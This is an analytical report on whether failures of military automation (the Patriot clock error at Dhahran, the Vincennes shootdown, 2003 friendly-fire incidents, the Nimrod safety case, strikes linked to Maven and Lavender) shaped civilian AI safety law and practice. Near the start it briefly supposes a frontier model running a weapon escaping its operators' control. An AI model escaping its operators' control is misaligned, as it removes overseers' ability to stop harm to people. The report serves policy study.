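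The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime, so a developer might have to decide whether its own customer, the US government, had broken the law before it could tell whether it had to report. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. A company seems unlikely to volunteer a report on that basis.

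The other type is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, and this part of the definition has no exclusion for the federal government. If a frontier model were running a weapon and escaped its operators' control, the developer would apparently have to report it even if the Pentagon were the customer. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might remove the duty to report. None of the known incidents would qualify. The small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was running software trained to recognise particular objects, not a frontier model.

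New York has largely copied these definitions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT's summary of the amended RAISE Act, shows that the state kept the exclusion for lawful federal activity but shortened the deadline. DWT also notes that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. Under that definition, Palantir would have no duty to report a failure of Maven unless it had trained a frontier model itself, although it probably knows far more about how Maven behaves than the supplier of one component does.

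| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Could it reach the known battlefield incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No. Military use is exempt, and the incidents happened outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train frontier models | 15 days | Very unlikely, though a loss of control over a frontier model might count in future |
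| New York's RAISE Act | The same, if they offer the models in New York | 72 hours | As in California, and the amended law takes effect only on 1 January 2027 |

Other developers might learn little even from a report that one of the two states received. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027 it will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. New York's first summary is due a year later and will go to the governor and legislative leaders. California's officials may pass individual reports to the legislature or the federal government, so a few people could learn the details, but a standards committee would probably see only aggregate figures.

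### Institutes without a channel

Government AI institutes have the technical staff to understand a failed targeting system, and they have links to defence. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Commerce Department listed the Department of Defense among the agencies the center would work with on evaluations. But this work was mainly about what advanced models might let an attacker do, such as launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and not about why a country's own military software had failed. These institutes also do not govern military AI, as Schaake complained in 2024.

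The American centre could try to obtain military findings. The Department of Defense's instruction allows its components to share safety information with another federal agency that has "similar airframes or systems". The two sides need a formal agreement, the agency's staff must sign nondisclosure agreements, and the agency must offer similar information in return. The centre might be able to offer findings from its tests of civilian models. It could not publish the privileged findings it received, but it could perhaps use them to design better tests. The British institute would find this harder, because the rules for foreign partners provide for sharing only with their military safety agencies, which may not pass the information on.

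Aviation has a working channel between the military and civilian bodies. The same instruction requires the US military to review safety changes ordered by the FAA and consider them for its own aircraft. After accidents involving only military aircraft, the military must give civilian transport authorities whatever information it decides would promote air safety. Parts of the department with large industrial operations also take part in a data bank where government and industry exchange records of failed parts and materials. The military therefore has an established way to report a cracked bolt to outsiders, but the instruction provides no comparable way to report a fault in a trained model, perhaps because it dates from 2011.

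The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the main international review of the science, and drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries. It covers only "general-purpose AI systems". That category includes the kind of language model that Maven uses to process documents, but it does not naturally include a drone trained to find propane tanks, or a program like Lavender that scores people on how likely they are to be militants. A reader who took the report for a survey of all AI safety could easily miss the systems most closely linked to the known deaths.

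### Databases that record military events

Incident databases are the exception among civilian bodies because they cover military incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The OECD's definition of an incident includes injuries, human rights violations and damage to property, with no exception for war. The OECD's monitor has entries on Minab and the Zaporizhzhia drone, and the AI Incident Database has one on the Kargu-2 in Libya.

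The civilian record includes these events but lacks the information that would make it useful. Better editing would fix the errors in the OECD's entry on Zaporizhzhia, but it could not have settled whether Maven contributed to the strike on Minab, because the evidence was secret.

One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database is meant to record technical causes. It sorts incidents by the system's goal, the technology it used and the reason it failed, and editors mark each label as "known" or "potential". This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but nobody has applied the scheme to the whole database. An editor could hardly enter a known technical cause for the Kargu-2, since it is not established that the drone's autonomous mode was on, so an engineer looking for confirmed causes would find none for that incident.

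The databases can still help with the trace test, because if a future standard cites an entry on Minab, the link will be easy to find.

### The response went to arms control

Governments have responded to autonomy in war mostly through weapons diplomacy. According to Bruun and colleagues, the group of experts that meets in Geneva under the 1981 weapons treaty spent ten days in 2025 working through a draft text. The group had a mandate to prepare the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. Many states support an outline that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and limit the rest. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate.

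Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the amount of control required to vary with the situation, but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan thought humanitarian law already required such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance for obeying the law but not itself a legal requirement.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted to take five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

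A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, covers military AI more broadly, including decision-support software. The series has been losing support. The third summit was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026, and fewer than half of the states present endorsed its outcome. The summit closed about three weeks before the strike on Minab, so any lessons diplomats have drawn from that strike will have to appear elsewhere.

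Arms control is a reasonable way to respond if the problem is that armies use dangerous weapons, because states have to agree on limits and no civilian standard can do that for them. But negotiators can use an incident without knowing its cause. Nobody had established what the Libyan drones did, so a civilian engineer could not do much with the report about them. UNIDIR could still cite them as a reason to settle the argument over definitions.

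The talks have come closest to civilian matters in New York, where representatives of 96 states attended two days of UN consultations in May 2025. Many welcomed the chance to discuss the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, such as by police. A rule on that subject would be close to a civilian AI safety norm. So far states have only discussed it, and Bruun and colleagues do not connect the discussions to any particular battlefield failure.

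### The case for keeping military AI separate

Recital 24 gives two reasons for the EU's exemption. The first is that the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If the EU had tried to license its members' targeting systems, it would have been claiming a power they had never given it. The second is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

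That second argument is stronger than it may first appear, because civilian product law tries to stop products from hurting people, and a weapon is meant to hurt people. Humanitarian law starts from that fact. The questions under humanitarian law are whether an attacker distinguished between civilians and combatants, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. A market regulator would have no particular skill in answering them.

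Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems, though exempt, already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Secrecy also has a real purpose, because a published explanation of why a model mistook a truck for a missile launcher could show an enemy how to disguise a launcher.

One critic, Slijper, doubts that existing defence standards are enough, because military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring to stay in line with civilian requirements. Another, Ajanovic, thinks it would be better to put safeguards and human rights protections into military uses before anything crosses over to civilian use. Humanitarian law applies to the attack, not the software, so a commander who reasonably relied on bad information may have acted lawfully even if the program that supplied it was faulty.

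The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act may affect the flow of lessons less than both sides think. The best-known incidents involved American, Israeli and Russian systems in places where EU law does not apply, so Europeans would learn nothing new about Minab or Lavender if the exemption were repealed. Repeal would matter more for systems that EU members' own forces use, including NATO's version of Maven, but a regulator would still need access to classified records.

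The American safety privilege is a more promising target for reform, because changing it would not put any civilian agency in charge of weapons. Witnesses need to know that their statements will stay private. Investigators' conclusions may not need the same protection, since the NTSB publishes its conclusions and people still talk to it. The military could object that colleagues in a small unit can often tell from a finding who talked, but its own instruction already allows a safety centre to publish findings once it has removed the identifying details.

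That procedure might suit software better than aircraft. A civilian developer trying to prevent a similar fault would benefit greatly from knowing that a display had hidden the age of a record, or that reviewers had stopped opening recent images, and would not need to know where the strike took place or who approved it. A case like Minab would be harder, because the strike is so famous that a careful reader could probably recognise it from the fault alone. Under the present rules, that would be enough to keep a safety report on it unpublished.

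## Air-defence accidents and what civilian engineers took from them

Older air-defence accidents are more likely than the recent wars to show feedback into civilian engineering. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Investigators published explanations each time, and civilian engineers have had decades to use them. The clearest evidence of influence on civilian work comes from the 1991 failure.

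### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time. This was a battlefield autonomy incident because the targeting software lost track of the missile, which contributed to the deaths.

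A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then examines only that region, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire.

The prediction requires the time in seconds, but the computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary has no exact way to write 0.1, just as decimal has no exact way to write one third. The digits go on forever (0.000110011001100...), and the Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits to hold them. Arnold's *The Patriot Missile Failure* (2000), a mathematician's teaching page, works through the consequences. Cutting off the remaining digits made the stored value too small by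 about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the calculated time was behind by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The exact distance depends on the assumed speed, on which GAO was inconsistent. Its table of range-gate shifts implies about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second).

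| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 1,676 metres per second (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Army officials told the auditors that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which would happen after about 20 hours.

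This arithmetic is correct but does not fully explain the failure. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since startup. If both clock readings are slow by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes the error.

Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made further inquiries and found that programmers had modified the software during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They had added a more accurate way to convert the time, but had not put it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed the conversion.

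If two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours, software that uses the old conversion for both calculates a gap of 0.999999 seconds, which is close enough. If it uses the old conversion for the first pulse and the new one for the second, it calculates about 1.34 seconds and looks too far along the missile's path. Leaving the old code alone would have done less harm here. But even a perfect clock might not have saved the barracks, because Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

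### A warning without a number

According to GAO, the Army office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

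Army officials could have found the 20-hour limit by simple extrapolation from the Israeli figure, but they didn't try because they assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. That assumption was reasonable given the original design. Engineers had built Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. But in Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place to guard fixed sites.

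The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. A crew that knew the limit could have fixed the problem by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right, since the software tape still had to travel within the country.

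### From an audit report to the classroom

Outsiders learned all this because the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO whether software was to blame. The auditors read the relevant programs, checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves, and took part in a simulation. No outsider is known to have had similar access to the software in any of the recent cases. GAO released the report on 27 February 1992, a year and two days after the attack.

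The journal *Science* covered it two weeks later. Skeel read that article and published his explanation in July in *SIAM News*, a periodical for applied mathematicians. By autumn 1997 the case was in Arnold's course notes, *CSE/MATH 455*, and an Italian university's teaching site has a copy of the notes printed in 2019. *Disasters due to rounding error*, a University of Texas page, says the audit report has "less than the full story" and directs students to Skeel. The textbook *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective* has practice problems based on the failure, and the 2023 blog post *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* includes one of them.

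The Dhahran case also appears as an example in MITRE's *CWE-1339*, an entry on numbers stored with too little precision in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses for practising programmers. The entry wrongly dates the attack to "the eve of the Iraqi invasion of Saudi Arabia", and its wording incorrectly suggests that the Scud, not the Patriot, miscalculated the time. It advises developers to move to a more accurate representation of numbers. That is sensible in general, but the Patriot programmers had already begun to do it, and the trouble arose because they had done it in only some places.

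Dhahran easily passes the trace test, since teachers and MITRE name it and the timing is right. The difference test is much harder to pass. ISO/IEC (2024) warn about the same problem in the final draft of their standard on vulnerabilities in programming languages, using one tenth as the example. The draft's bibliography lists the inquiry into the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after launch in 1996, but not the audit report on Dhahran. It also lists David Goldberg's well-known guide to computer arithmetic, which came out in March 1991, too soon after the attack to be a response to it.

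Programmers already knew about rounding errors and would have kept teaching them without Dhahran. The case gave them a memorable example, which may well have made students more careful, but none of this evidence shows that it changed what civilian programmers are required to do. Its lessons about half-applied fixes and vague warnings seem to have spread less widely than the one about rounding.

### The airliner and the Vincennes

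On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and can fire at them automatically, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

Official inquiries mostly blamed human error under stress. Kahn and colleagues also emphasise the stress. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had suggested an attack might come that weekend.

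*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, puts more of the blame on the people who designed and bought the system. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued unsuccessfully for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators therefore had to subtract successive altitude readings themselves in the middle of a battle. The Navy's investigation report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

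Ding also discusses a reconstruction by a Navy officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and it may have changed the airliner's number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, the crew may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. Decades later, it is still not settled which of these problems designers should learn from. An alert about changed track numbers would address the first, and a clearer display would address the second.

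The Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias on any of these accounts, because the crew either misread correct data or asked for data about the wrong aircraft, rather than deferring to a machine that was wrong. An engineer who learned from the accident would try to make the machine's information easier to understand, rather than tell people to trust it less.

### The friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

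The Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq are much closer to examples of automation bias. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

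In Hawley's account, commanders responded to the Tornado shootdown by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could remain in automatic mode without firing. About a week later, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so his order caused one to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker, and found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

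An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. According to Ding, it found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly and that exercises had already exposed the problem, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

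The armed forces partly learned from these accidents. The Air Force stopped letting batteries fire without its approval, even in self-defence. The Army added checks before a launch and began teaching crews to question how the system had classified an object. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

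### Nine attacks and 41,000 flights

The crews also faced a statistical problem that better equipment would have reduced but not removed. Iraq launched nine missile attacks during the campaign, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Imagine a system that detects every real missile and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 friendly flights. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 41 false ones, so the share of alarms that were real would be

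9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18%.

The system would correctly identify 99.9% of friendly flights, yet fewer than one in five of its alarms would be real. For 99% of alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about 1 friendly flight in 450,000.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. Patriot batteries actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or about 1 for every 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights must have stayed well out of range. Friendly aircraft still made up a large share of the batteries' targets. Hawley counts two out of 11 engagements. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents out of 12, apparently by including the F-16, which the Patriot did not shoot at.

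Engineers who design alarms for fraud, intruders or faulty machines face the same problem whenever what they are looking for is rare, as do doctors who screen healthy people for uncommon diseases. The calculation is a standard exercise in statistics courses. A civilian rule about false alarms would therefore probably fail the difference test even if its drafters had cited Patriot.

### Whether to blame training or procurement

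Hawley traces the trouble to Patriot's automatic mode, whose firing logic designers adapted from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nuclear attack would have justified taking large risks, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after the Gulf War, believing Patriot had done well against Scuds, and then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less.

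Hawley first recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, and that they practise on difficult cases instead of repeating drills. He also criticises the Pentagon's usual way of buying software, in which developers settle the requirements first and leave most of the serious testing until the design is nearly complete.

Ding makes that last criticism the main explanation. Under this "waterfall" method, soldiers first try the software when it is too late to change its basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have made the 2003 accidents much less likely, because they would still have had very little time and poor information when deciding whether to overrule the system. The two accounts overlap a good deal, and Ding relies on Hawley as a witness. They differ mainly on the effect better training could have had.

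Ding's explanation fits Dhahran very well, because the people maintaining the software did not know how long crews were running it. It also fits the friend-or-foe identification faults, which people had noticed before the war. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because the false track came from an interaction between radars that testers might easily have missed.

There is weaker evidence that a different method would have prevented such accidents. Ding offers one contrasting case, a flight-planning tool from an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run. When the tool had problems during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, engineers worked with its users and fixed it within 12 hours. One 17-day evacuation isn't enough to establish that working this way would make a missile battery safer. Since the waterfall method was normal at the Pentagon, it presumably also produced many systems that never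 had a serious accident.

If Ding is right, useful knowledge mostly has to pass from civilians to the military. He notes that commercial firms have long experience of developing software in short cycles with constant user feedback, and suggests they could help the Pentagon do the same. Hawley's point about Safeguard is also familiar to civilian engineers. They often cite Ariane 5, whose guidance software came from an earlier, slower rocket, as a warning about reusing software.

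### Patriot and Aegis beside Tesla, Airbus and Boeing

The 2024 CSET study by Kahn and colleagues is the most direct attempt to combine military and civilian lessons. They divide the causes of automation bias into user, technical design and organisational factors, and use a separate case for each.

Tesla's cars show how users can contribute to accidents with automated systems. In 2016, a driver on Autopilot was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and he died in the crash. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts, but the update came with no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written instructions.

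Airbus designs its software to stop pilots from pushing a plane beyond its safe limits, while Boeing designs its software to warn them but let them override it. Both approaches have good safety records when a company applies them consistently. Kahn's team argues that Boeing applied its approach inconsistently when it added new flight-control software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots. Two 737 Max crashes later killed 346 people.

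Patriot and Aegis show how organisations can use similar automation differently. Both offer a similar range of settings, from manual control to automatic firing, but the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to make the decisions themselves. Patriot crews trusted the system too much, and the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, made a fatal mistake even though the system's data was correct. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy is safe by itself.

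The comparison is useful, but it rests on a few accidents, 15 years apart and in very different conditions. The study also credits Patriot with "consistent success" in the Gulf War, which is hard to reconcile with its failure at Dhahran.

The study draws its recommendation for user qualifications from the Tesla case and its recommendation for consistent design from the aircraft makers. Only the recommendation for regular policy reviews rests on the military cases, and a civilian reader could have reached it without them. The official French report on the 2009 crash of an Air France jet into the Atlantic had already linked the crew's behaviour to the culture and organisation of their work.

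Kahn and colleagues mention in passing a clearer case of military experience reaching civilians. Researchers first developed the idea of a "high-reliability organisation", one that does dangerous work with few accidents, by studying aircraft carriers. Health-care researchers have since examined it extensively. But the idea came from watching crews succeed, so it is not feedback from an incident.

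### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the civilian rule that most resembles a lesson from Patriot. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

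Article 14 passes the timing test, since the European Commission proposed it in 2021, but it fails the trace test because neither the article nor Recital 73, which explains it, mentions a weapon or a military accident.

It also does badly on the difference test, because the idea has a well-documented civilian origin. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1998 paper on automation bias in "high-tech cockpits" by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick. In simulated flights, pilots missed problems that the automation failed to report and acted on false warnings that their other instruments contradicted. Some later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors.

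The paper appeared five years before the 2003 shootdowns, so the term "automation bias" cannot have come from them. It seems instead to have passed from civilian research into accounts of the shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who later used it to describe the Patriot crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". For their own definition, they cite a 2012 review from a medical informatics journal. European lawmakers could have learned about automation bias from research on aviation or medicine without reading a report on air defence.

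The Vincennes accident is harder to rule out as an influence, because it preceded the cockpit experiments and drew psychologists' attention. Ding quotes Richard Pew, who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association that designers needed better ways to take operators into account from the start. The accident may have helped win attention for research on people and automation in general. But the ship's crew made nearly the opposite mistake to the one Article 14 describes, and no known document connects the accident to the article.

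The wording of the Act also suggests that its drafters did not work from the Patriot investigations. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and Article 26 requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time a person needs to check a recommendation, or requires anyone to measure how often people overrule the machine. Hawley found similar weaknesses in the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined and which in practice could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

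## Human control, safety cases and testing methods with military roots

Hawley's "warm body" is the arrangement that campaigners against autonomous weapons had tried to ban a few years earlier. They demanded "meaningful human control", a phrase researchers have since applied to cars. AI developers have also adopted safety cases, hazard analysis, red teaming and formal testing, all of which armed forces use. But engineers can borrow a method from the armed forces without learning from military failures.

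### A demand about weapons that did not yet exist

In March 2012, the British campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over each attack. The paper was a commentary on a British doctrine note about unmanned systems, according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*.

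The Pentagon had already issued a looser requirement in 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 obliges designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this arguably the first official reference to human control.

The campaigners worried mainly about the future. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), which announced the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, acknowledged that some deployed weapons already made the final choice of target. It warned of what would follow if such weapons could also move more freely by themselves. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) told diplomats that fully autonomous weapons could be ready "within years, not decades".

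The idea of human control came from fears about autonomous weapons and from official policy, not from a recorded accident. Campaigners deliberately sought a ban before the first disaster. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 may have made their warnings easier to believe, but no known document shows that the shootdowns prompted the demand for human control.

The phrase soon became vaguer. UNIDIR noted that people were dropping the words "individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon and others meant control over each use of it. The difference matters for a missile battery in automatic mode, because the officer who switches it on controls the battery but does not choose each launch.

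### From attacks to overtaking

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control in a way that also suits civilian machines, with two necessary conditions. The tracking condition, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) explains it, requires a system made up of people and AI to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one responsible human.

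This definition is more demanding than a rule that a person must approve each decision. Suppose Lavender marked a man as a militant because he had inherited his brother's phone, and an officer approved the name after 20 seconds. The system would fail the tracking condition despite the officer's approval, because the reasons for attacking one brother did not apply to the other. The definition is less demanding in one respect, because a machine can meet it with nobody at the controls.

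*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) applies the conditions to Tesla drivers. A driver's reasons can be moral (e.g. obeying traffic rules), strategic (e.g. getting home), tactical (e.g. overtaking) or operational (e.g. steering a certain way). If the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car tracks that reason only if the driver considers the lane change smooth.

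Researchers are still working out how to measure meaningful human control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), volunteers in a driving simulator overtook other vehicles on a two-way road. The car controlled its own speed and shared the steering with them in one of two ways. The study combined measures of how people drove and how much control they felt they had, because earlier work had no direct way to test whether such a car supports meaningful human control. It considered only the driver, although responsibility for an automated car may also lie with its maker, regulators and the government.

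Civilians borrowed the principle of human control from the weapons debate, and the borrowing is well documented. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, stated that the principle was first suggested for "future weapon systems", in a passage reproduced by NGI, an EU consultation site. The group applied it to automated vehicles as well. The statement and the timing are good evidence of borrowing, though the principle came from campaigners and diplomats more than from soldiers.

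The difference test is harder to meet, since cars already had drivers and regulators could have arrived at the principle of human control without a weapons campaign. Not all regulators adopted it, either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* points out that the US Department of Transportation had stopped assuming that automated systems need human control. The case does not count as feedback, because there is no incident to trace it to.

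### A civilian method in military words

Researchers who write about safety cases for AI often take their definition from the British Ministry of Defence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites the ministry for its definition, as does *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Ortega proposes that AI companies write a "national security case" before releasing a model, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of its claims. But he models the reporting system on American civil aviation, nuclear power and biological research, not on military practice.

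The safety case is also civilian in origin. Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Buhl and colleagues say it spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following set rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* likewise credits the oil, nuclear and rail industries, which developed safety cases after inquiries into their failures. Defence adopted the method later, and the ministry now requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys.

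Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI model might contain:

- The objective is a limit on risk, for example a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people.
- The argument explains why the model meets the objective, perhaps because it is not capable enough to help anyone cause such an event.
- The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model do dangerous things.
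- The scope states when the argument holds. A developer might allow for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and write a new case after that.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Besides listing completed tests, the developer must explain why passing them means the risk is low.

### The aircraft that was safe on paper

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people aboard, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during refuelling, had reached a very hot pipe.

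This was a wartime aircraft accident, not a battlefield autonomy incident. No weapon or software was choosing targets, and nobody had fired at the plane. It is relevant because the aircraft had a safety case, and researchers now cite that document's flaws when they write about AI.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken about four years to prepare and cost £400,000. The people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Meanwhile, in November 2004, a hot-air duct of the kind that later ignited the fuel ruptured on another Nimrod.

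In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed XV230. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not deal with that either.

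Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were very long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the conclusions were right. He called the result "paper safety" and thought it worse than useless, because it gave people a false sense of security.

He still wanted to keep the method. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter documents themselves, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind everyone that the aim was to manage risks, not to assume safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry considered and rejected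 risk cases.

### From Nimrod to AI

Fifteen years after the review, AI researchers revived the risk case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) cites Haddon-Cave's analysis of the crash and recommends that regulators read a risk case alongside each developer's safety case. Outside experts would write the risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous. The two sides would then debate in person, putting the AI system "on trial".

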